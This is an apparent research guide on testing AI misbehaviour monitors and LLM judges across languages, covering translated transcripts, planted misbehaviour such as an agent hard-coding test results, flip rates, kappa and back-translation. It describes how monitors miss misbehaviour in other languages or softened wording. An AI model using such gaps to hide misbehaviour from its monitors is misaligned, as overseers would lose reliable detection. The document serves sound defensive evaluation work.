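Agrawal and colleagues propose using the comparison in reverse, as a quick check on the human translations. If models do much better on a machine translation of the same items, the human translation should be rechecked. Hupkes and Bogoychev treated their human translations as the gold standard, but by this reasoning the Russian, Swedish and Urdu ones are worth rereading.

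It also helps to have another person translate part of the subset independently. If the monitor's accuracy differs by 5 points between two human translations, a 7-point difference between a human and a machine translation is weak evidence of an effect specific to machine translation.

### Thresholds set on translated text

A monitor's threshold can also depend on who translated the test items. Teams often set a confidence threshold so that verdicts above it are nearly always right and people need to review only the rest. To test whether such a threshold works in other languages, Du and colleagues chose one for each decision model at which 95% of the accepted answers in English were correct. At the same threshold, 90.6% of accepted answers were correct in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers was twice as high in Tamil as in English.

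Outside English, the models' accuracy fell more than their confidence, by an average of 3.5 points compared with 1.8 across all languages and tasks. A team can correct the confidence threshold with labelled items in the target language, and 200 of them brought accuracy in Tamil back to 94.5%. But more answers then fall below the threshold. To keep 95% accuracy, the models could accept only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 86% in English.

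On human-translated items, accuracy fell by 1.9 points more than confidence. On items translated by GPT-6 Astra, the two fell by nearly the same amount. The two sets of items had different mixes of tasks and languages, but the paired control on Tamil reading questions shows a similar pattern. There, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 3.9 points with human translation and by 0.6 points with GPT-6 Astra's. A team that tested its monitor only on model-translated transcripts might conclude that the English threshold is safe to use in Tamil. If the team then used the monitor on text written directly in Tamil by people or a model, the monitor could confidently label more misbehaviour as benign than the test suggested.

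### Softened wording

Misbehaviour often involves language that a translator may soften. For example, a translator might turn "I'll fudge the numbers" into the equivalent of "I'll adjust the numbers", which could describe honest work. In *From One to Many* (2024), the toxicity scores of 1,000 toxic English comments fell after translation into every language tested except Portuguese. The scores came from an automatic classifier, so the drop may partly reflect how well the classifier handles each language.

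That experiment concerns translation in general, and there is less evidence about how often professional translators soften a text. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tried to guard against softening when it translated safety tests from Singlish, the English-based everyday language of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In workshops, language professionals created reference translations by choosing the most accurate of several machine translations, or by writing their own when these had lost nuance or toxicity. This protects the label, but under the rules above the result counts as a mixture of human and machine translation. The paper then compared machine translations with these references using numerical representations of meaning, and the two scored about equally well. Similarity scores of this kind can miss a dropped "not", as Wang and Hu found with LaBSE, so they may also miss a dropped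 insult.

Softening might help to explain one of the most extreme results in Du and colleagues. On a human-translated set of toxic texts, the models were 37 points less accurate in Swahili than in English, and 20 points less accurate in Thai. But the models may simply handle toxic Swahili badly, and their accuracy averaged only about 57% even in English. An audit of the Swahili labels could settle whether softening contributed to the gap.

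### Native text and long transcripts

Even a perfect Swahili translation of an English transcript is not what a model would have written in Swahili. Hupkes and Bogoychev give some idea of how much this matters by comparing translated English questions with 500 questions that native speakers wrote in each language about topics of local interest. Averaged over the models, scores on the two sets differed by up to about 15 points in a single language. For GPT-4o, the difference ranged from 22 points in one direction to 14 in the other. The differences largely cancelled out across languages and didn't change the ranking of the models. They come from the topics as well as the wording, so they don't isolate the effect of translation.

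Models working in other languages also do things that no translator would add. When Sapenov and Savelka asked Claude questions in Kazakh, it sometimes reasoned partly in Russian and switched languages within a response. They noticed because one of them speaks both languages. A monitor for Kazakh transcripts has to handle these switches, but a subset translated from English would probably contain none. The team therefore also needs transcripts that the model wrote in the target language, labeled by people who can read them.

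The three studies that compare human and machine translation all used test questions, most of which are far shorter than an agent's transcript. If 200 transcripts average 1,500 words, each language requires 300,000 words of translation, or 120 working days for someone who translates 2,500 words a day. Using only short transcripts would reduce the work, but the monitor may find evidence more easily in them. Cutting each transcript down to the passage with the evidence makes the monitor's task even easier and shows the translator where the evidence is. A team that can't afford full translations could take excerpts of the same length from misbehaving and benign transcripts, with enough surrounding text to hide the label. The team would also need to run the monitor on the English excerpts, because results on translated excerpts can't be fairly compared with results on full English transcripts.

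## Changing misbehaviour and translation separately

Comparing a human and a machine translation of the same transcript shows how many errors machine translation causes, but not which of its faults are responsible, because the two translations differ in many ways. A team can find out by editing the transcripts to add or remove misbehaviour and to make the translation better or worse, then recording how each change affects the monitor's flags. Since the team decides which transcripts get which change, misbehaviour and clumsy wording can't go together by accident, as they can in transcripts collected from real use.

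### Four versions of each transcript

A factorial experiment tests every combination of its factors. Here the factors are misbehaviour (present or absent) and translation (good or poor), so each transcript has four versions. The table shows invented flag rates for a monitor that reads all four versions of 100 transcripts.

| | Good translation | Poor translation | Effect of poor translation |
|---|---|---|---|
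| Misbehaving | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Benign | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Effect of misbehaviour | +0.75 | +0.35 | |

On average, misbehaviour raises the flag rate by (0.75 + 0.35)/2 = 0.55, and poor translation raises it by (−0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.10. These averages understate how much translation quality matters. Poor translation reduces the effect of misbehaviour from 0.75 to 0.35, and its own average effect is small only because the extra misses partly cancel the extra false alarms.

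The interaction is the change in the effect of misbehaviour, 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40. The interaction would be zero if the monitor detected misbehaviour equally well in both kinds of translation. With 100 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to −0.24, assuming the four rates are independent. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many transcripts.

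The averages also give misbehaving and benign transcripts equal weight, although misbehaviour is usually rarer. If 5% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, poor translation raises the overall flag rate by 0.95 × 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.28. It also lowers the share of flags that are correct from 31% to 9%.

A separate threshold for poor translations would not fix this. Raising the threshold until the monitor flagged only 10% of benign transcripts could not make it flag more misbehaving ones, so sensitivity would be 0.75 at best, compared with 0.85 in good translations. If poor translation had raised every score by the same amount, both flag rates would have gone up and a higher threshold would have solved the problem.

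### Building the versions

The four versions should differ only in what the team means to change.

1. The team starts with a benign transcript and writes a misbehaving version with as few edits as possible, for example by having the agent hard-code a test result. It makes a harmless edit of similar length in the benign version, so that the monitor can't react to signs of editing.
2. A translator translates the shared text once and the edited passages separately. Translating the two whole transcripts independently would introduce other differences.
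3. The team makes the poor translation from the good one by adding the same faults to both versions, such as odd word order, wrong agreement and idioms rendered word for word.
4. Bilingual readers label all four versions without knowing which is which.
5. The monitor scores every version with the same prompt and threshold.

Step 4 matters because the added faults may remove the evidence of misbehaviour. If 22 of the 100 misbehaving transcripts lost that evidence, the monitor would flag those 22 at the benign rate of 0.40, and that alone would explain the drop from 0.85 to 0.75.

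### Positive and negative controls

The well-translated misbehaving transcripts are a positive control: the monitor should flag them. If it flagged only 20% of them, the planted misbehaviour might be too subtle or the monitor might read Swahili badly, and poor translation could not lower the detection rate much further. Running the monitor on the English versions shows whether it can detect the planted misbehaviour at all.

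The badly translated benign transcripts are a negative control, because nothing in them should cause a flag. The rise from 0.10 to 0.40 measures false alarms due to poor translation. It doesn't show whether these false alarms come from clumsy writing in general or from the monitor's poor handling of Swahili.

To separate these, the team needs English text that is clumsy but has never been translated. An editor can introduce the same kinds of faults into the English transcripts. Translating the transcripts into Swahili and back would also make them clumsy, but it could change their meaning. The table shows how often three invented monitors flag benign text.

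| Benign text | Dislikes clumsy writing | Struggles with faulty Swahili | Distrusts Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clumsy English | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Good Swahili | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Poor Swahili | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The monitor that scores clumsy writing as suspicious may improve if its rubric is changed to state that bad grammar is not evidence of misbehaviour. The one that misjudges faulty Swahili needs better translations or a judge that is better at Swahili. The one that treats Swahili itself as suspicious raises false alarms even on good translations, so better translations would hardly help. If the test left out clumsy English, the first two monitors would look identical.

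This comparison works only if the faults are about equally bad in both languages. Counting minor and major errors per sentence, as MQM does, is a reasonable way to match them.

### Invariance and sensitivity to change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose two measures for experiments of this kind. Invariance, S, is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that shouldn't matter. "Construct sensitivity", R, is the share that change after an edit that should matter. R differs from a monitor's sensitivity, which counts flags rather than changed verdicts. To test a monitor, one could measure S by making the translation clumsier and R by planting misbehaviour.

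R means little without S. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has a perfect R of 1, but its S is 0. A judge that always answers "benign" has an S of 1 and an R of 0. R also counts changes in the wrong direction, so a judge that decided every yes/no verdict by coin toss would score 0.5 on both measures. Chen and colleagues therefore don't interpret R when S is below a minimum set in advance.

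The researchers tested whether seven judges could detect scientific claims that went further than their evidence. A language model edited the claims. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90.

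The judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of the edits that shouldn't matter (mean S = 0.945), but after only 32% of those that should (mean R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. Six of the seven judges had a lower R than the coin-tossing judge, so ranking judges by R without considering S would be misleading.

Judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all", but only 21% of deleted hedges. Evidence of misbehaviour can depend on equally small differences in wording, such as "I could skip the scan" versus "I will skip the scan".

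These results come from English sentences about science, and most of the judges were small, inexpensive models. Stronger monitors may detect more, particularly when the misbehaviour is blatant. The bound on S is useful in any case. In the factorial example, poor translation must have changed the verdict on at least 30% of the benign transcripts and 10% of the misbehaving ones, so S is at most 0.80. A team that only checked whether planting misbehaviour changed the verdict would have missed the effect of translation quality.

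### Do judges prefer machine-translated text?

The invented monitor is harsher on poor translations, but real judges may favour them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave judges pairs of answers in the same language. People had written or translated one answer, and the other was that answer machine-translated into another language and back. The two differed in length by at most 5%.

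In the parallel condition, both answers are correct, so a judge can only prefer one for its style. In the perturbed condition, the machine version contains a planted error, and the judge should choose the human version. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times. Bias severity is the share of these consistent choices that favoured the machine version. If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and picks the machine version in 40 of those 160, its bias severity is 0.25.

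The table gives the perturbed results for a judge without any extra training, averaged over languages with much, some or little available text.

| Type of answer | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to instructions | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |
| Reading tests | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| Summaries | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |

In lower-resource languages, the judge more often preferred an answer with an error. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards translationese, but a judge that overlooks errors in those languages would produce the same pattern. A judge that could not tell the answers apart would have a bias severity of about 0.5. The highest value for any language was 0.472, for instructions in Yoruba, so the judge chose the correct human answer more often than not in every language. Its results in Yoruba look more like guessing than like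 a preference for machine translation.

The parallel condition would be better evidence of a stylistic preference, but Zhang and colleagues do not tabulate its results separately. They also say that they put the errors in the perturbed pairs into the machine version, but in two of the three printed examples the error is in the human wording. If many of the pairs were made that way, the results provide little evidence about translationese.

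A full factorial design would also include pairs where the human answer has the error and the machine-translated answer is correct. Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer in 27% of pairs when the error is in the machine-translated answer. If it also picks the wrong answer in 27% of pairs when the error is in the human answer, it overlooks errors equally in both. If it picks the wrong answer in only 5% of those pairs, it favours machine-translated text.

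A monitor with such a preference might treat translated misbehaviour too leniently. A team therefore can't assume that poor translation will cause false alarms.

### A classifier that sees only the translation

If a monitor does well on a set of translated transcripts, the team should also check whether a surface baseline could do as well. A surface baseline is a simple classifier that can't see the evidence the monitor is supposed to use. For translated transcripts, its inputs could be the quality-estimation score, the length relative to the English source, the number of untranslated words and the amount of repetition. Another input could be how easily a language model can predict the text from an English translation, since Zhang and colleagues found that the machine-made answers judges preferred tended to be easier to predict this way.

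The team trains the classifier to predict the misbehaviour labels and tests it on other transcripts, keeping all versions of one transcript on the same side of the split. Suppose the monitor's AUROC is 0.80. If the classifier reaches 0.78, nearly all of the monitor's score could have come from features of the translation. If the classifier reaches 0.52, those features hardly help to predict the labels. A high classifier score doesn't prove that the monitor used the features, only that this set of transcripts can't rule it out. The clumsy-text monitor described earlier benefits from this weakness in the transcripts.

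Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in label sets widely used to grade judges. Their surface models used only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. In four public sets of paired answers, these models picked the preferred answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, so surface features may have partly influenced the voters. Short strings of characters also carry some meaning, so the models had some information about content.

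An attempt to remove a surface cue failed in RewardBench, another of the four sets. According to Chen and colleagues, it was designed to keep preferred answers from being the longer ones. In the released data, the preferred answer was the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer beats chance. A team that discards its clumsiest misbehaving transcripts could likewise reverse the cue, because clumsiness would then suggest that a transcript was benign.

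In the factorial set, the translation classifier should have an AUROC of about 0.5, since good and poor translations are equally common among misbehaving and benign transcripts. A clearly higher value means that planting the misbehaviour introduced a difference the classifier can detect, for instance because the planted passages contain more untranslated technical terms. The team should remove this difference before testing the monitor.

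### Word counts against prompted monitors

Simple classifiers are sometimes better than language models at analysing chains of thought. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to compare methods of doing this. One method uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it uses each word and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. A logistic regression then learns which words predict the label. Other methods, called probes, use the model's internal activations. The language models used as monitors were versions of GPT-5.2, prompted with a task description and sometimes a few examples.

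On six of the nine tasks, the best simple classifier beat the best monitor. When tested on data unlike their training data, the word-frequency models and every kind of probe also scored slightly higher (on sensitivity multiplied by specificity) than the monitors, on average across the seven yes/no tasks. Ivanova and colleagues warn that seven tasks are few for an average. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* (2026), which presents five such tasks, likewise found that methods trained on task data could do well while standard monitors struggled to generalise.

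The gap was especially large for predicting whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (words or parts of words). To get reliable labels, the researchers continued each partial chain of thought 50 times and kept it only if at least 45 continuations agreed. Half of the test items were positive, but on new data the monitors answered "yes" for at least 93% of items and did worse than chance. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90.

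A long chain of thought is more likely to be near its end, so length alone could have helped predict the answer. The researchers therefore included equal numbers of positive and negative items within each 500-token length range. A team with enough real transcripts can do the same for translation quality by matching transcripts that show misbehaviour with benign ones that have similar quality scores.

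A monitor may do worse than a word-frequency model because it lacks information that the simpler model learned from labelled examples, not because it relies on surface features. A prompted monitor receives few or no such examples. Most of these tasks also involve predicting what a model will do next or how an intervention affected it, so the monitors may do better at recognising misbehaviour that is already in the text. Even so, a word-frequency model is worth running as a second baseline, since it takes little compute. It should not replace the classifier that uses only translation features, because it also uses words like "fake" and "bypass", which may be real evidence of misbehaviour. It must be retrained for each language.

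### Planted misbehaviour and artificial errors

Both kinds of edit may differ from the misbehaviour and translation errors that occur in real use. A planted passage is often short and explicit, while real misbehaviour can be spread over many steps. Real translation errors are probably more common in difficult technical passages, which may contain the evidence of misbehaviour, but errors added at random won't be concentrated there.

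Chen and colleagues' experience also shows that planted edits often don't work as intended. Three people checked 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. One type of edit was supposed to turn a single observation into a general claim, but the annotators agreed that it had made the claim stronger in only 26 of 45 cases. Padding was supposed to be harmless, but the model added phrases like "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In the first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought one version claimed more than the other in 67% of cases. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so often that the researchers dropped the padding edits.

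Using a model to check the edits can bias the test. An early version of the pipeline kept an edit only if a model classified the claim as broader than before. The model rejected all 12 of the confidence-raising edits it saw, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. A set filtered this way would contain only the changes that models already flag, so the test would overstate the judges' accuracy.

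Planted text can also be easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues ran their surface models on a dataset in which each label followed from how the text was produced, and the models were right on 99.6% of pairs. If a language model writes all the planted misbehaviour, a monitor might learn or guess the labels from style alone.

The benign transcripts contain no planted misbehaviour, so the rise in false alarms from 0.10 to 0.40 doesn't depend on how realistic the planting is. The team can make the translation errors realistic by using the output of a weak translation system as the poor version, once bilingual readers have confirmed that the labels still hold. This gives the team less control over the errors.

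The team can also start from transcripts of real misbehaviour and replace the incriminating passages with innocent ones. The misbehaving versions are authentic, and only the benign ones are edited. If the misbehaviour runs through the whole transcript, some of it may survive the edit, so readers who don't know what was removed should label the result.

Finally, the team can compare flag rates on planted and real misbehaviour in good translations. If the monitor flags 85% of the planted cases but only 60% of the real ones, the planted cases are too easy, and the experiment probably understates the damage from poor translation. Suppose poor translation lowers these rates by 10 points each, to 75% and 50%, and raises the flag rate on benign cases to 40%. In poor translations, misbehaviour would then raise the flag rate by 35 points for planted cases but only 10 points for real ones.

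## Comparing a judge's verdicts across languages

Planting misbehaviour in transcripts takes a lot of careful editing. An easier test keeps the content the same and varies the transcript's language, the language of the judge's instructions, and whether the transcript is translated into English first. The judge's verdict should be the same in every version.

### The grid

The team starts with English transcripts and Swahili translations that preserve their labels. It then runs several judge models in each of these set-ups:

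| Set-up | Text the judge reads | Language of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A | English original | English |
| B | Swahili translation | English |
| C | Swahili translation | Swahili |
| D | The Swahili, translated back into English | English |

Each possible cause has its own contrast:

- **A against a repeat of A** shows how much the judge's verdicts vary when nothing changes.
- **A against B** shows the effect of the text's language. A difference can come from the judge's reading of Swahili or from errors in the translation.
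- **B against C** shows the effect of the instructions. The transcripts are identical, so their translation can't be the cause, but a bad translation of the instructions can.
- **B against D** shows how much the judge's reading of Swahili matters, although the second translation can add errors of its own.
- **One judge against another in B** shows weaknesses that belong to one judge. If only one judge's verdicts change between A and B, lost evidence is an unlikely cause, because all the judges read the same translation.

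If the monitored model wrote the Swahili itself, set-up A doesn't exist, but you can still make the other contrasts. With 200 transcripts, three judges and two runs each, the grid needs 4 × 3 × 2 × 200 = 4,800 automated verdicts and no human ones.

### Flip rates and repeat runs

The flip rate is the share of items on which a judge's verdict changes when only the language changes. Suppose a judge gives different verdicts in English and Swahili on 24 of 200 transcripts, a flip rate of 12%. If the judge then grades the English transcripts a second time and changes its verdict on 8 of them, or 4%, the difference attributable to language is 8 percentage points.

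The subtraction is slightly too simple, because noise can also cancel a flip that the language caused. If x is the share of transcripts whose usual verdict depends on the language, and noise affects all transcripts equally, then

0.96x + 0.04(1 − x) = 0.12

so x is 8.7%. It matters more that the judge may be noisier in Swahili. If a repeat run in Swahili changes 8% of the verdicts, noise alone would produce about 6% flips between the languages, and only about 6 points remain. The team should therefore repeat the run in both languages.

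*Does the Judge Prefer English?* measured how often judges change their verdicts when the language of the answers changes. It used 419 pairs of answers, each with a label for the answer that better follows the instruction. GPT-4.1 Mini converted the pairs into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to keep every mistake. Four judges gave a different verdict than they had in English on 10.7% to 14.4% of comparisons.

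The study had no repeat runs, so the closest thing to a baseline is how much each judge's verdicts changed when it saw the same pair in the opposite order. Like language, order should not affect the verdict.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by using Chinese | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 10.3% |
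| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.1% | 9.3% |

Translating the whole comparison changed about as many verdicts as swapping the order of the two answers. Many of these verdicts may be close calls that any small change can reverse.

GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts went from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 14.1% of comparisons, and its accuracy fell by 6.2 points (counting ties as wrong). So about 10% of the verdicts became wrong and 4% became right. If the verdicts were equally noisy in both languages, these two figures would be about the same. All four judges had an imbalance too large to be due to chance.

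An automatic check of the conversion flagged 19 items for missing text, severe shortening or changed numbers. Excluding them lowered the flip rates only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%. But the check would have missed a dropped "not", and no bilingual reader reviewed the items.

The study also tested whether judges favour English by showing them a correct English answer next to its Chinese translation. The four judges called a tie in 82.3% to 97.5% of cases. When they chose one, all four picked the Chinese version more often. A team could adapt this test for a monitor by showing it the same transcript in two languages and asking which version is more suspicious.

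### Fleiss' kappa

A flip rate compares two languages. Fleiss' kappa summarises agreement among many by treating each language as a separate rater:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of language pairs with the same verdict, averaged over transcripts. If a judge flags a transcript in four of five languages, six of the ten pairs agree, so that transcript contributes 0.6. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is p² + (1 − p)² if the judge flags a share p of all versions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

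Kappa depends heavily on how common flags are, as two invented sets of transcripts in five languages show.

| | Versions flagged | P | Pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the versions flagged | 50% | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Few versions flagged | 5% | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

In the second set, the judge flags a quarter of the transcripts, each in only one language. If some of the transcripts contain misbehaviour, the low kappa is a valid reason for concern, because the judge never flags the same transcript in two languages. If they are all benign, 95% of the judge's verdicts are correct, and kappa is low because its few false alarms fall on different transcripts.

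The best-known result on the subject comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), which tested five judges on five tasks with parallel texts, in 25 languages altogether. The judges either marked an answer as correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. The paper gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values in its main results average 0.24 for the yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades.

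All the answers in the experiment were correct reference answers, so an ideal judge would accept every one. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of them on reading questions, yet its kappa was only 0.14. The kappa formula implies that any two languages got the same verdict about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted only 65.6% of them, and two languages got the same verdict only about 79% of the time. GPT-3.5 therefore gave the same verdict across languages more often, despite its much lower kappa. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, which also scored mostly reference answers, found kappas near zero despite substantial raw agreement and attributes them to the same skew toward one verdict.

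So a kappa of 0.3 doesn't mean that judges contradict themselves on most items. The experiment also didn't test how consistently they recognise wrong answers, because it included none. The equivalent for a monitor would be testing only on benign transcripts.

Fu and Liu suggest a majority vote of three open models to improve consistency. The vote had a higher kappa than the worst model in eight of ten comparisons, but a higher kappa than the best model in only two. A team that can identify the most consistent judge on its own transcripts may gain little from voting.

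### The language of the instructions

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tested nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges on four tasks in 27 languages. Compared with plain English instructions, instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale. They lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 and the two Qwen models' by 0.20 and 0.10. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16.

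Both of the larger effects may have causes other than the language. Gemma's scores with plain English instructions were unusually low, and the other prompts raised them to about the level of the other judges' scores, so much of the rise may only reflect a poor baseline. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so part of Aya's drop may come from bad translations.

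Translating the instructions had little effect on a stronger judge in a smaller test. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate customer-support dialogues in Estonian. When a native speaker translated the instructions into Estonian, the ratings changed by less than 0.05. A team can't assume that either result applies to its own monitor, but it can check by running set-ups B and C.

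The prompting study also tested a prompt asking the judge to translate the text into English internally and then score it. This doesn't separate reading from judging, because the judge still sees the original, and if it misreads a Swahili idiom it will probably mistranslate it too. In set-up D, a different system should do the translation.

### Rankings and double-centering

Some teams use a judge only to rank models. If the judge lowers every model's score equally in Swahili, the ranking doesn't change. Chung and Freienthal tested whether rankings stay the same across languages. Six models wrote dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications, and GPT-5-mini rated 100 dialogues per model in each language. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both languages minus the number in the opposite order, divided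 by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, so if the order reverses in three of them, τ is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

For grammar, readability and fluency, τ was at least 0.70 between the three languages. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, and conclude that the judge's coherence scoring doesn't transfer across languages. However, the average coherence scores in the same paper imply nearly the same ranking in all three languages. Between Estonian and Hungarian, the only changes are that the two lowest models swap places and the top two become tied, which gives a τ of about 0.8. The coherence result should be recomputed from the released data before anyone relies on it.

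The judge also had to infer the specifications from each dialogue, and the printed averages for this task do show the models' ranking changing between languages. GPT-4.1-mini came first in Estonian and fourth in Hungarian. But the judge may not be the cause, because each model wrote new dialogues in each language and may have followed the specifications better in one than in another. Using translations of a single text would rule out that explanation.

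The ranking of judges can also change with the language. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six judges score the same software work on 55 tasks, with prompts in eight languages. They ranked the judges by the average score each one gave, so a reversal means that one judge gives higher scores than another in one language and lower scores in a different one. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o's average score was 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges reversed significantly.

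Their correction, double-centering, estimates how far each judge's average in a language departs from what its general strictness and the language's general level would predict:

departure = cell average − judge's average − language's average + overall average

Here is an invented example with three monitors that score the same transcripts for misbehaviour from 0 to 100.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Language average |
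|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Swahili | 20 | 34 | 36 | 30 |
| Judge average | 30 | 32 | 43 | 35 |

Judge 1's departure in English is 40 − 30 − 40 + 35 = +5. Subtracting each departure from its cell gives the corrected scores.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure in English | +5 | −7 | +2 |
| Departure in Swahili | −5 | +7 | −2 |
| Corrected English score | 35 | 37 | 48 |
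| Corrected Swahili score | 25 | 27 | 38 |

Before the correction, Judge 1 scored higher than Judge 2 in English and lower in Swahili. After it, Judge 2 scores higher in both. Every judge still has a 10-point gap between English and Swahili, which could mean that translation lost some of the evidence or that all three judges are too lenient in Swahili. Double-centering can't distinguish these explanations because it removes only differences between judges, a limit that Mahmood and colleagues state.

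The correction forces the scores into the same order in every language, so their consistency is no evidence that they are right. On tasks left out of the estimate, the correction raised the average τ between languages from 0.65 to 0.90, which shows that the departures are fairly stable from task to task.

Mahmood and colleagues tested correctness on a set of answers with human preferences. When they averaged five judges' scores, agreement with those preferences rose from 68.7% to 76.6% after the correction. This is puzzling because the departures in each language always add up to zero (in the example, 5 − 7 + 2 = 0), so subtracting them can't change the average of all the judges. The gain probably comes from some other step, perhaps the treatment of ties, which counted as disagreements.

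For a monitor, the departures are more useful than the corrected scores. Judge 2's +7 in Swahili is a reason to read its Swahili flags first. The estimates need a lot of data, though. With 55 tasks, the margin of error in the study was about 10 points, so a departure of 7 could have been noise. A departure is also only relative to the other judges, so if Judges 1 and 3 both miss misbehaviour in Swahili and Judge 2 finds it, Judge 2 will still be the one that appears to depart.

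### Judging again in English

*Who Pays More for Safety?* tried unusually thoroughly to rule out translation and the judge as causes of a language gap. The test questions were harmless but looked risky, such as how to kill a Python process. GPT-5-mini compared each answer from a safety-trained model with one from a version of the same model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The "safety cost" is how often the judge preferred the second version's answer, with partial credit for ties. Averaged over five languages, it was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma 3 and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. It was about the same for Llama 3.3 and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3.

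The researchers first checked the quality of GPT-4o's translations of the questions using CometKiwi. Average scores ranged from 0.77 for Chinese to 0.83 for Korean. They argue that this 0.06 difference is far smaller than the gap in safety cost and so can't plausibly explain it. But the two numbers are on unrelated scales, and a small difference in average quality can hide a few errors that matter. Chinese had the lowest quality score but the smallest gap for both Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, which is better evidence against translation quality as the explanation, although CometKiwi scores aren't strictly comparable between languages.

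Native speakers then rated 50 questions in Korean and 50 in Chinese. The average score for preserving the meaning was about 4.8 out of 5 in both languages, and 82% of the questions got full marks. No one rated the Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese questions. The questions are close to the line between harmless and harmful, so even a slight change of meaning in the remaining 18% could affect whether a model treats a question as dangerous.

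These checks covered only the questions. The models wrote their answers directly in each language, so the judge's reading of those answers needed a separate test. The researchers translated 2,700 pairs of Chinese, Korean and Thai answers into English with Google's translation system and had GPT-5-mini compare the translations. If the judge's poor reading of Korean had caused the Korean gap, judging in English should have closed most of it, but it closed about 1 point of roughly 13. The Chinese and Thai gaps grew by 1 to 2 points.

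Individual verdicts changed more than these averages did, but without a repeat run in the original language, we can't tell how much of that change was noise.

Other checks changed the gap more. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it fell from 12.7 to 10.5 points in Korean and from 9.6 to 7.9 in Thai. Keeping only pairs of similar length reduced Gemma 3's gap from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0, so part of the original gap was related to length. On ordinary questions that don't look risky, the gap was 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and about zero for Qwen2.5. A judge with a general problem in these languages would probably have produced a gap on those questions too. Together, the checks make a good case that most of the gap is real for Qwen2.5, and a weaker one for Gemma 3.

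The result may not apply to monitors. Both answers in a pair went through the same translation system, so faults that affected both could cancel out. A monitor usually scores one transcript at a time, so translation faults can't cancel out in this way.

### What back-translation repairs and hides

The same judge gives three verdicts on each transcript, one for the English original, one for the Swahili translation and one for the translation back into English. The pattern of these verdicts suggests where the problem is.

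| English original | Swahili | Back in English | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | No flag | Flag | The judge overlooked the evidence in Swahili |
| Flag | No flag | No flag | The first translation lost the evidence, or the judge and the second translation system misread the same passage |
| Flag | Flag | No flag | The second translation lost the evidence |
| No flag | Flag | No flag | Clumsy wording, or Swahili itself, caused a false alarm |
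| No flag | Flag | Flag | The first translation added something that looks like misbehaviour |

Any of these patterns can also be noise, so the team should count them over many transcripts and compare the counts with those from repeat runs.

With back-translation, the judge's weak Swahili no longer matters because the judge doesn't have to read any. But back-translation cannot restore evidence that the first translation removed, such as the word "not".

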